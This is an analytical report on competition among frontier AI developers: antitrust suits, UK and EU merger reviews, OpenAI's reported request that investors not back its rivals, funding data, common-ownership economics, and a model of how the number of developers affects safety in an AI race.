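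The foreclosure argument is easier to make here than for investors, because one contract covers a large share of the phones in use. But an iPhone owner can install a rival's chatbot as an app. Apple and OpenAI could compare this with the direct sales in Omega. SpaceXAI could reply that Microsoft lost its case even though people could download Netscape's browser.

In September 2026 X and SpaceXAI dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI (Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). OpenAI asked to see their confidential settlement with Apple, but the court ruled that it was not relevant to the remaining case (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

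### The UK and EU reviews

British and European regulators have examined the partnerships mainly under merger law, where the main question is how much influence the investor has gained over the developer. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, a much lower bar than control. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review. In 2024 the CMA had found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic fell below the thresholds for turnover and market share. The CMA did not decide in any of these cases whether the partnership harmed competition.

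In March 2024, Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, another developer. The CMA went further in this case and treated the hiring as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. Krishnamurthy, however, says the deal effectively removed a potential competitor from the market.

The European Commission can review a deal only if it finds that one company has gained lasting control over another, which is a stricter test than material influence. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft had not gained such control over OpenAI. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that her officials would next ask for more information about the exclusivity clauses in the companies' contract, to find out whether they could harm competitors.

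Merger law in the EU and UK would not cover an investor's promise not to fund a developer's rivals, because the promise gives the investor no influence over any company. A regulator would have to use the rules against restrictive agreements, either Article 101 of the EU treaty or Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act. Unless it could show that the purpose of the promise was to restrict competition, it would have to work out, as an American court would, how much of the available money the promise had made unavailable to rivals.

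## Whether rivals were in fact starved of money

No court or regulator has worked out how much money OpenAI's request of October 2024 kept from its rivals. The three companies on OpenAI's list that train language models, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), have since raised roughly $160 billion between them, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so the request did not starve them of money. A smaller loss is harder to rule out. A rival may have raised its money later or on worse terms than it otherwise would have, and a company that investors turned away at the start has no funding history to examine.

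### The model developers on the list

Anthropic had raised less than $10 billion before the request, most of it from Amazon and Google. By September 2026 it had raised more than $130 billion. This included $13 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $30 billion early the next year, according to KPMG's quarterly review of venture funding, *Venture Pulse* (2025, 2026). Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May 2026, although Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026) noted in *Venture Monitor* that investors had already committed $15 billion of that.

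OpenAI's investors helped to fund these rounds. Coatue, which jointly led the $30 billion round, also holds OpenAI shares. Bloomberg Law reported that Altimeter was also expected to join that round, although it had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever. Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* reports that at least a dozen OpenAI investors took part.

xAI had raised about $6 billion before the request, and it raised another $6 billion in December 2024. Fidelity, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX all joined that round, less than three months after buying OpenAI shares. If OpenAI asked these three not to back xAI, they ignored it almost at once. xAI then raised $10 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX absorbed it that February in a merger that Stanford and colleagues value at $250 billion.

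xAI's chief financial officer did tell the court that one venture investor had stayed away because of OpenAI's condition. Even if he was right, xAI found plenty of others.

SSI is a harder test of the claim because it had no product, revenue or rich parent company. It raised its first $1 billion in September 2024, weeks before the request, from investors including Sequoia, which already held OpenAI shares. In the second quarter of 2025, SSI and Thinking Machines Lab, another new developer, raised a combined $4 billion, according to PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* (2025). About half went to SSI.

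In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI, which called the investment "substantial". The companies did not disclose the sum, but Dunya News' *Nvidia invests $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence through strategic partnership* (2026) put it at $5 billion. Nvidia had announced a $30 billion investment in OpenAI five months earlier.

SSI expected the money to let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." If that is accurate, SSI waited to expand until its research was ready, not because it lacked money. But a company that had struggled to raise money would have good reason to say the same.

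### The search companies on the list

Perplexity also kept attracting investors. It reached a $20 billion valuation around September 2025, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Could Double Down on Perplexity. AI Startup Seeks $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported that Nvidia was in talks to join a new round worth billions of dollars. In early October 2026, *Perplexity Valuation 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) found that most published valuations still traced back to a single round in 2025, so the new round may not have closed by then.

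However, Perplexity's success is weak evidence about the number of frontier developers, because the company does not train its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. According to Huxiu's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), it pays companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to use theirs. Its annualised revenue tripled to more than $750 million between the start of 2026 and August, which would have attracted investors regardless of what OpenAI had asked of them.

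Glean, which is also not a frontier developer, raised $150 million in June 2025 at a valuation of $7.2 billion, up from $4.6 billion the previous September. None of the five companies had shut down by December 2026. xAI, the only one to lose its independence, still trains frontier models as part of SpaceX.

### How many investors back both OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026 WIRED searched PitchBook, which tracks private investments, for investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It found about 90, almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's, according to NDTV. About 30 of them were private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often diversify their investments. The rest were angel investors (wealthy individuals who fund young companies) and traditional venture firms.

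In the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, The New York Times found at least 95 investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic in PitchBook's records that September. PitchBook then listed about 230 investors in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic, so the shared investors made up about 41% of OpenAI's and 32% of Anthropic's. These percentages had hardly changed since June. The five additional shared investors may have bought stock over the summer, or PitchBook may have learned of older purchases.

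Both counts are approximate. Private companies do not have to publish their shareholders, so PitchBook misses some investors. It also includes some who bought shares on the secondary market, from employees or earlier investors. These purchases give the developer no new money. If a fund buys $50 million of Anthropic shares from a former employee, the fund becomes a shared investor, but Anthropic has no more to spend on computing. Such purchases can still help a developer indirectly, by making its shares more attractive to staff and future investors.

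More seriously, the counts do not separate investors who received OpenAI's request from those who did not. A fund that bought Anthropic shares in 2023 and OpenAI shares in 2026 counts as a shared investor, but it never had to choose between complying and refusing. The counts also give a fund that invested $5 million the same weight as one that invested $5 billion. Fidelity's purchase of xAI shares in December 2024 is better evidence, because Fidelity had just joined the round in which OpenAI reportedly made the request. Anthropic's announcement of its $65 billion round is also useful, because it concerns new money. It listed 31 investors, at least 13 of which also held stakes in OpenAI.

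Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures have backed OpenAI but not Anthropic, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst have backed Anthropic but not OpenAI. Thrive led OpenAI's October 2024 round, and Reuters named it in its report on OpenAI's request to investors, so it may have been complying. But it had also invested so much in OpenAI that it had reason to avoid helping a competitor anyway. Nobody has reported a similar request from Anthropic, yet Menlo and General Catalyst haven't backed OpenAI. Firms evidently have their own reasons to avoid backing rivals, so Thrive's and Khosla's loyalty to OpenAI doesn't show that the request worked.

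Venture firms had also turned Anthropic down long before October 2024. More than 20 rejected its early pitch because they saw it as a science project, according to one of its investors. Its first backers came largely from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

### Where venture money went in 2026

A new developer could run short of money even if no investor promised exclusivity, because OpenAI and Anthropic raise so much of the available funding. *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026) reports, using Crunchbase data, that companies worldwide raised $189 billion in venture funding in February 2026, and that 83% of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless car company Waymo. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion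 of the $510 billion total for the first half of the year, or 43%.

The share was lower over a longer period. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reported figures from another data company, CB Insights, for the nine months to September. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion out of $698.3 billion, about a third of the total. In the third quarter alone, OpenAI raised $10 billion of $187.2 billion, or about 5%, and Anthropic had no round of similar size. The most striking figures therefore come from a few enormous rounds, and the share for any one month depends heavily on whether one of them closed that month.

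Even a very high share need not mean that other companies received less. Stanford and colleagues give the percentage of American venture money that went to rounds of under $100 million, from which one can work out the sums:

| Period | All US venture funding | Share in rounds under $100 million | Amount in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $215.2 billion | 43.8% | about $94 billion |
| 2025 | $319.2 billion | 33.1% | about $106 billion |
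| First half of 2026 | $412.7 billion | 12.5% | $51.4 billion |

Smaller rounds' share of funding fell by more than two thirds, but at the pace of the first half they would still raise about $103 billion in 2026, more than in 2024. The giant rounds seem mostly to have added to other funding, perhaps because much of the money came from technology companies and sovereign funds that would not otherwise have backed small start-ups. The figures cover every industry, though, so they could hide a fall in funding for young model developers.

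Several young developers raised very large sums. Companies founded since 2022 received half of all capital invested worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), and a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each. SiliconANGLE's list of billion-dollar rounds in the second quarter includes Ineffable Intelligence in Britain and Prometheus in the United States. Advanced Machine Intelligence had raised $1 billion in the first quarter, and the French developer Mistral, which OpenAI left off its list, raised $3.5 billion in the third. Some of these companies work on specialised systems and may never train a general-purpose frontier model, but investors were willing to fund ambitious newcomers.

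Founders without famous names may have had a harder time. CB Insights recorded 18% fewer venture deals worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and the median deal was only $3.4 million. But Stanford and colleagues expected a record number of American companies to raise a first venture round in 2026. They noted that founders can now build on existing foundation models without training their own, so most of these first rounds probably don't affect the number of frontier developers.

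The remaining venture money is also more concentrated. Funds of $500 million or more held 58.7% of the money that venture firms had raised but not yet invested, up from 39.9% a decade earlier, according to PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025). This could make exclusion easier, since an incumbent would need promises from fewer firms. But a fund large enough to finance much of a rival's round by itself gives up more by promising not to invest, and would want more in return.

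Corporate investors matter even more. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026) attributes 87.9% of the value of American AI venture deals to them. Such figures often count the full value of any deal a corporate investor joins, so their actual share of the money is probably lower. Nvidia alone invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026.

Anthropic and SSI could both turn to companies that wanted to sell them chips or computing, and these investors had little to gain from having fewer customers. This is the strongest reason to doubt that promises from venture funds could starve an established rival of money. But corporate money often comes with purchase commitments. If OpenAI's request pushed a rival away from an ordinary fund and towards a cloud company, the rival might have raised just as much but ended up less independent.

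### What else limits the number of developers

Computing costs are a far more visible obstacle than investors' promises. SSI has raised about $8 billion in total. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, so SSI's money would have lasted about 13 months at that rate. Costs have risen since then. A newcomer that wants to match the leaders has to persuade investors to accept that expense for years before it can show them a product.

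Developers also can't buy chips that aren't available, even if they have the money. SSI's agreement with Nvidia gives it both money and access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest computing platform. Selling shares to a supplier can thus be a way to secure chips, so a developer with only financial investors is at a disadvantage.

A shortage of talent can also hold rivals back. Stanford and colleagues describe the people who can build frontier models as scarce and concentrated on the American West Coast, particularly around San Francisco, so a well-funded company elsewhere may fail to hire enough of them. The same scarcity can help a newcomer whose founder is well known in the field, since investors gave SSI $1 billion largely because of who was running it. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) argued that the barrier to launching a new AI company is relatively low, which is true of a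 company that builds on somebody else's model but much less true of one that has to train its own.

Acquisitions and hiring deals like Microsoft's with Inflection can remove a developer even if it has no trouble raising money. Huxiu reported that Nvidia first discussed a similar deal with Perplexity, in which it would license some of Perplexity's technology and hire some of its employees. xAI stopped being an independent company when SpaceX bought it, but the number of frontier developers did not fall, because SpaceX kept training the Grok models. The purchase may even have made xAI more likely to survive, since SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares that June.

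Each of these obstacles would exist even if OpenAI had never asked its investors not to fund rivals. They can also add to the effect of exclusivity, since a rival that needs more money is easier to shut out.

### Developers that investors' promises cannot reach

Investor exclusivity could not have eliminated every rival frontier developer, because Google and Meta pay for their models out of profits. Chinese developers are also largely unaffected, although some now depend on outside investors. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun each raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They raise most of their money from investors OpenAI never asked for exclusivity, and American rules already restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, so OpenAI's request could hardly have cost them much funding.

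Several of these companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them are months behind the leading closed models. A start-up can adapt one for far less than it would cost to train a comparable model from scratch, so it can get fairly close to the frontier without a large funding round. To reach the frontier itself, it would still need to pay for large training runs. This matters for safety because limiting the funding of a few American companies would leave many others with access to nearly the same capabilities.

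### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of OpenAI's request would require knowing how much its rivals would have raised without it, which nobody can observe. Growth in their funding is weak evidence because funding for the whole industry was growing very quickly. Struta (2025) found that investors put $37.23 billion into generative AI companies in 2024 and $73.60 billion in the first three quarters of 2025.

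Suppose a rival raised $1 billion before the request, and money for AI companies then doubled. The rival might have expected to raise $2 billion. If the request reduced that by a tenth, the rival would raise $1.8 billion. An observer would see that its funding had grown by 80% and conclude that the request had done no harm.

Exclusivity could also lower the price rivals get for their shares. A company that raises $2 billion at a valuation of $18 billion before the investment sells 10% of itself. If a few interested funds drop out and the others value it at only $14 billion, it has to sell 12.5%. The reported sum is the same, but the founders and staff keep less of the company and have less to sell in the next round.

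The five companies on the list are also a poor sample of those that exclusivity might hurt. OpenAI presumably named them because they looked strong, and strong companies can replace an investor who drops out. A smaller developer may have only one fund seriously interested in it, and a fund anxious to stay on good terms with OpenAI might avoid anything that resembled a competitor, even if OpenAI had not named it. Some researchers may have considered starting a developer but kept their jobs after two or three investors gave discouraging answers, and they would not appear in PitchBook's records.

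This limits what the fundraising totals can prove, though it isn't evidence that the harm occurred. The totals refute the claim that OpenAI starved Anthropic, xAI or SSI of money, and they make it unlikely that the request reduced the number of frontier developers by removing one of those three. They can't show whether the request raised those companies' cost of capital or discouraged others from starting.

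Better evidence would start with a list of the investors who received the request, which only OpenAI and the investors have. A researcher could then compare their investments in the companies OpenAI listed with their investments in similar companies it left off, such as Mistral and Cohere. Suppose 40 investors received the request. In the two years before it, eight of them backed a listed company and four backed an unlisted one. In the two years after, eight backed a listed company and ten backed an unlisted one. If the number backing a listed company had also risen by six, it would have reached 14. The request might therefore have deterred six investors, even though the number backing a listed company did not fall.

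The researcher would still need to check other explanations. For example, shares in the listed companies may have become too expensive for some funds. If investors who never received the request showed the same pattern, the request probably did not cause it.

Internal documents would be more direct evidence. A fund's emails might show that it wanted to invest in xAI and declined because of OpenAI, or that it used OpenAI as a polite excuse for a decision it had made on price. A rival's records might show that a round shrank, or that its valuation fell, after an OpenAI backer withdrew. Lawyers for xAI could demand such documents if its antitrust claim goes ahead. They would find it much harder to trace the researchers who never started a company, and would probably have to rely on those researchers' memories of why investors said no.

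## Whether shared investors soften competition between developers

Dozens of investors hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PitchBook records cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer, even though OpenAI reportedly hoped to keep its investors from backing its closest competitors. Companies with the same owners may have less reason to compete, so a count of frontier developers could overstate how many are independent. Economists call this kind of shared investment common ownership, and they have argued since 2014 about how much harm it does.

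### The common ownership hypothesis

Suppose two airlines of equal size fly the same route. The first cuts its fares, takes passengers from the second and earns 20 more in profit. The second has to cut its own fares too, and earns 35 less. An investor who owns a tenth of only the first airline gains 2, but one who owns a tenth of both gains 2 and loses 3.5, and would have preferred the first airline to leave its fares alone.

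The economist Isabel Tecu helped to start the modern debate over the hypothesis that common ownership weakens competition. In *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* (2021), she breaks the hypothesis into three assumptions: companies earn more when they compete less, owners want to maximise the value of everything they own, and companies take their owners' interests into account. Anyone who accepts all three has to accept the hypothesis.

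Most of the argument is about the third assumption. Few people believe that fund managers ask airlines to raise fares on particular routes, but they may not have to. A price war is hard work, and an executive may be happy to avoid one unless an owner insists. An investor who owns only that airline has reason to insist, while an investor who owns the whole industry can do nothing. Tecu also cites research which found that executives' wealth depends less on their own company's performance when its owners hold more of its competitors.

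### The modified HHI

The ordinary Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) treats every company as independent. Economists developed a modified version, the MHHI, that adds a term for each pair of competitors with a shared owner:

MHHI = HHI + the sum of sⱼ × sₖ × wⱼₖ over all pairs of competitors

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the two companies' percentage market shares, and wⱼₖ is the weight that company j gives to company k's profits compared with its own. Each pair counts twice, once from each company's side. The weight depends on what each owner i controls and what it owns:

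wⱼₖ = Σᵢ (γᵢⱼ × βᵢₖ) ÷ Σᵢ (γᵢⱼ × βᵢⱼ)

β is an owner's share of a company's profits and γ is its share of control, which researchers usually measure by votes.

Take two developers with half the market each, which gives an HHI of 50² + 50², or 5,000. One investor owns 20% of both, and each developer also has a separate owner with the other 80%. Votes are in proportion to shares. On the top line of the fraction, the shared investor contributes 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The 80% owner contributes nothing, because it has no stake in the competitor. The bottom line is 0.2² + 0.8², or 0.68. The weight is therefore about 0.059, which means that each developer treats a dollar of its competitor's profit as worth about 6 cents of its own. The added term is:

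2 × 50 × 50 × (0.04 ÷ 0.68) ≈ 294

The MHHI is then 5,294. If the shared investor's stakes carry no control, γ is zero for that investor, so the numerator is zero and the index returns to 5,000. If the investor has votes in one developer and only non-voting shares in the other, half of the added 294 points remain, or 147, because the developer in which it votes still has a reason to compete less aggressively with the other.

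The result depends heavily on who else owns the companies. If 800 shareholders with 0.1% each replace each company's 80% owner, the denominator falls to 0.0408 and the added term rises to about 4,900. The index would then be close to a monopoly's 10,000, although the shared investor still owns only a fifth of each company. The formula assumes that one large shareholder almost always gets its way when the other shareholders are small and dispersed. That may be realistic for a routine board election, but it is less plausible for product pricing.

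### The airline study and its critics

The debate began with a study of American air fares, *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2018. The study used a government sample of a tenth of all airline tickets from 2001 to 2014. It treated each route as a separate market, which made it possible to follow the same airline on the same route as its competitors' ownership changed.

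Competing airlines often have the same large shareholders. In late 2016 the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines held almost half of it, and all seven were also among the ten largest shareholders of Southwest. By the end of 2014 shared ownership added about 2,000 points to the HHI of the average route, weighted by passengers. Under the US merger guidelines of the time, a merger in a concentrated market was presumed harmful if it added more than 200 points. Azar and colleagues estimated that shared ownership made fares 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners, in an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015.

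Fares and common ownership might have risen together for some other reason, so the researchers also looked at a takeover. In 2009 the asset manager BlackRock bought a competitor, Barclays Global Investors, and combining their holdings increased common ownership on some routes much more than on others. Airline shares were a tiny part of the deal, so BlackRock is unlikely to have bought the company in order to profit from higher fares. Fares rose more on routes where the two portfolios overlapped more. The researchers estimated from this that common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12% in total, and that the takeover itself added about half a percent.

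Tecu's article reviews the main criticisms, though she is defending her own paper. One criticism is that the MHHI includes market shares, and an airline's market share depends on its fares. An airline that cuts its fares gains passengers, which changes the index, so fares and the index can move together even if ownership has no effect. Pauline Kennedy and three other economists tried to solve this with a model that works out fares and market shares jointly, and they found no evidence that common ownership affects fares. But when they used three simpler measures of common ownership that leave out market shares, all three rose with fares. A different joint model, by Alex Park and Kyoungwon Seo, did find an effect.

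Other critics showed that the result depends on how researchers treat the data. Several airlines went bankrupt during the period, and shareholders have no formal control over a bankrupt company. The link with fares is no longer statistically significant if researchers set shareholders' control to zero in those quarters, but it gets stronger if they drop those quarters. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone also found that the link loses significance if shares that investors had reported as non-voting are counted as voting shares. Tecu objects that this overwrites real data, which seems fair, although she accepts that the ownership records have errors.

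The law professors Scott Hemphill and Marcel Kahan reviewed the ways a fund might soften competition and concluded that most lacked a strong theoretical basis, significant evidence that funds use them, or both. Tecu replies that incentives matter more than any particular mechanism, but concedes that acting on those incentives could be so costly in practice that nobody could measure the effect.

*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2021) separates airline investors' stakes in other airlines from their stakes in other industries. More shared ownership among airlines was associated with higher fares, but more shared ownership across industries was associated with lower fares. Holdings by the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, were also associated with lower fares. An investor who owns hotels as well as airlines may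 prefer cheap flights. A shared owner's interests therefore depend on what else it owns, and the largest shared owners of AI developers also have extensive holdings in other companies.

### What happens when start-ups share an investor

Venture investors often have a board seat and can refuse to put in more money, so it is easier to see how they might change a company's behaviour. Grennan and Lowry (2024), in *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape*, report that the proportion of start-ups with a shared venture investor rose from under 10% in 1995 to over 50% in 2018. They caution that measures designed for listed companies may not suit venture capital.

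The clearest evidence that a shared investor can hold a company back comes from drug development. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied what happened to a start-up's drug after a competitor's similar drug moved ahead in clinical trials. If the two companies shared a venture investor, the lagging drug was less likely to progress, and its company was less likely to get more funding. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's research magazine, the sample included 1,045 drugs in the first phase of trials, 481 American start-ups and 764 venture firms. Of the start-ups, 39% shared an investor with a close competitor.

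In 2012 the venture firm NEA had stakes in Rhythm and Intarcia, which were both testing obesity drugs. Rhythm's drug reached phase 2 trials that December. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. When a shared investor stops funding one company in this way, other venture firms often do not replace the money.

Li, Liu and Taylor found signs of two motives. The effect was stronger where research cost more, which suggests that investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. It was also stronger where the drugs were similar and there was little other competition, which suggests that investors wanted the winning company to have market power. Avoiding duplicate research can be good for the public. Categories with more shared ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture money, though this is only a correlation.

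Eldar and Grennan found contrary evidence in their study of state liability laws, where start-ups with a shared investor had more funding rounds and fewer failures. These start-ups also had 1.8 more venture capitalists on their boards and were more likely to be sold, sometimes to another company that the same investor owned. Such a sale is a success for the start-up's shareholders, but it can also leave one fewer independent company, so some of the measured benefits could come with less competition. Eldar and Grennan tested their method in several ways, including a survey of start-up lawyers, but acknowledge that something else may have changed in those states along with the law.

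The two studies disagree partly because they compare different kinds of companies. Two obesity drugs compete for the same patients, and the second to arrive may be worth very little. Eldar and Grennan used much broader industry categories, so a shared investor might own a payroll company and a video service, which can exchange contacts and good hires without taking each other's customers. They also averaged over all start-ups with a shared investor, whereas Li, Liu and Taylor looked at companies that had just fallen behind. An investor could help its companies on average and still abandon one of them once a close competitor pulled ahead. Leccese found something similar among technology start-ups, where the company a fund backed first tended to lose out to the one it backed later.

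OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the obesity drug makers, since they sell similar products to the same customers. But they depend far less on any one investor. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, so a venture fund's decision not to invest again would barely affect it.

### Small financial holders

Most of the investors that OpenAI and Anthropic share are funds with small stakes. They seem to have invested in both companies because they could not tell which would win. Tom Nicholas, a historian of venture capital at Harvard, says in WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* that few investors are convinced the market will have a single winner, or know which company it would be.

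A fund that owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic may well want them to charge more and stop duplicating each other's research, but it has almost no way to make them do so. Anthropic's founders control most votes through a single special share, so an ordinary fund would have very little weight in the company's decisions under the modified HHI. If OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, some of their customers would also leave for Google, Meta or Chinese developers, in which the fund may own nothing.

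### Cloud and chip companies as owners

Anthropic's corporate shareholders hold far larger stakes. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion, and Google owned 13.4%, worth about $147 billion, according to the final prospectus (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all.

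Google's stake in Anthropic includes shares from a $26 billion private sale to seven suppliers at the listing price. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, and that Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought the rest. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also own part of OpenAI.

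None of these shares in Anthropic carries a vote while its current owner keeps it, so under the modified HHI they give Anthropic no reason to compete less hard with OpenAI. They can still affect how the owners behave. Google competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, and it needs no vote in Anthropic to decide how hard Gemini should compete. If a customer worth $100 million in profit to either company switches from Claude to Gemini, Google gains $100 million but loses $13.4 million on its Anthropic shares. If the two companies were the whole market and equal in size, the stake would add 50 × 50 × 0.134, or 335 points, to the HHI, which is more than in the earlier example even though Google's shares have no votes.

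This use of the index is also less open to dispute than the airline study's, because economists built the index for companies that own part of a competitor. Critics of the airline study objected that it applied the index to financial investors instead. But Google still keeps more than 86% of what it gains by winning the customer, so its stake should reduce its competition with Anthropic only slightly.

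### A slower race, a faster one or more computing

Studies of common ownership do not settle whether these owners would want developers to do more research or less. Anton, Ederer and colleagues found in their 2018 paper *Innovation* that common ownership increases innovation where companies learn a lot from each other's inventions, and reduces it where a new product mostly takes customers from competitors. AI developers quickly copy each other's methods, which would give a shared owner a reason to want more research, but they also compete for the same business customers, which would give it a reason to want less.

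Investors that also supply computing profit when developers buy more of it. Suppose a price war costs OpenAI and Anthropic $1 billion each in profit. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and about 6% of OpenAI, at the valuation that OpenAI and its investors agreed in February 2026, so its share of the loss is about $206 million. But lower prices make people use the models more, so the developers have to rent more computing. If Amazon makes 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of computing it sells (an invented figure), its extra profit exceeds its share of the loss once the price war brings it more than about $690 million in extra sales. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone and owns much smaller stakes, would need even less in extra sales.

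The contracts between Anthropic and its suppliers also reward growth. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and that some of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. The exact targets are secret. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent, with 9% interest added to the debt. Anthropic will need a great deal of revenue to repay it.

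Amazon's shares in Anthropic are now worth more than all the computing that Anthropic has promised to buy from it over ten years, so Amazon might care more about Anthropic's profits than about selling it chips. If so, it might welcome higher prices for AI models. It would probably not welcome slower development, because Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation depends on the expectation that it will keep growing very fast, and a pause that cut the share price by 10% would cost Amazon about $16 billion. Softer price competition, unlike a slower race to build more capable models, would not directly give safety researchers more time.

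The larger risk may be that these owners favour one developer over another. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic made about 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also see Anthropic's prices through these marketplaces. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may put other customers' computing needs first, "including competitors in which they have invested". Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these partnerships, told Axios that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

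When chips are scarce, a cloud company could give its next data centre to the leading developer, treating one that has fallen behind much as NEA treated Intarcia. Anthropic's large cash reserves would protect it less against this than against a fund that stopped investing, because it would still need to find chips elsewhere. So far, suppliers have mostly continued to back rival developers. In February 2026 Amazon, already one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to protect Anthropic from competition.

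## The case that fewer developers make safety coordination easier

If a developer delays a model's release by three months for extra safety testing, a rival that skips the tests may take its customers and its lead. All the developers might prefer that everyone did the tests, since nobody would then fall behind by testing, but each wants some assurance that the others will do them too. Two or three companies could plausibly give each other that assurance, but ten would find it much harder.

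The main safety argument for having few frontier developers is that a small group might race less hard even without an agreement, and could more easily reach an agreement and check that everyone kept it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) starts from the same worry, that fierce competition distorts a developer's judgement of how much care is worth taking, but its remedy is for laboratories to coordinate on safety research.

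### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry in *Racing to the Precipice*, which later papers on AI races still cite. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

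A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that gives up all its precautions gains only one point on its rivals. If µ is 5, they may be several points ahead, but if µ is below 1, one point can be enough to beat even the most skilled rival.

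Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and if it does win it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e*/µ equals 1/*n*, so:

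s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Extra teams reduce safety because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about the dangers of its own AI.

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take precautions and weak ones take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. That team takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. The table applies the model's formulas to a few cases, with each cell giving the chance of disaster with two teams and then with five.

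| What teams know | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 | µ = 5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% → 60% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% → 67% | 19% → 44% | 3% → 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% → 67% | 23% → 45% | 10% → 22% |

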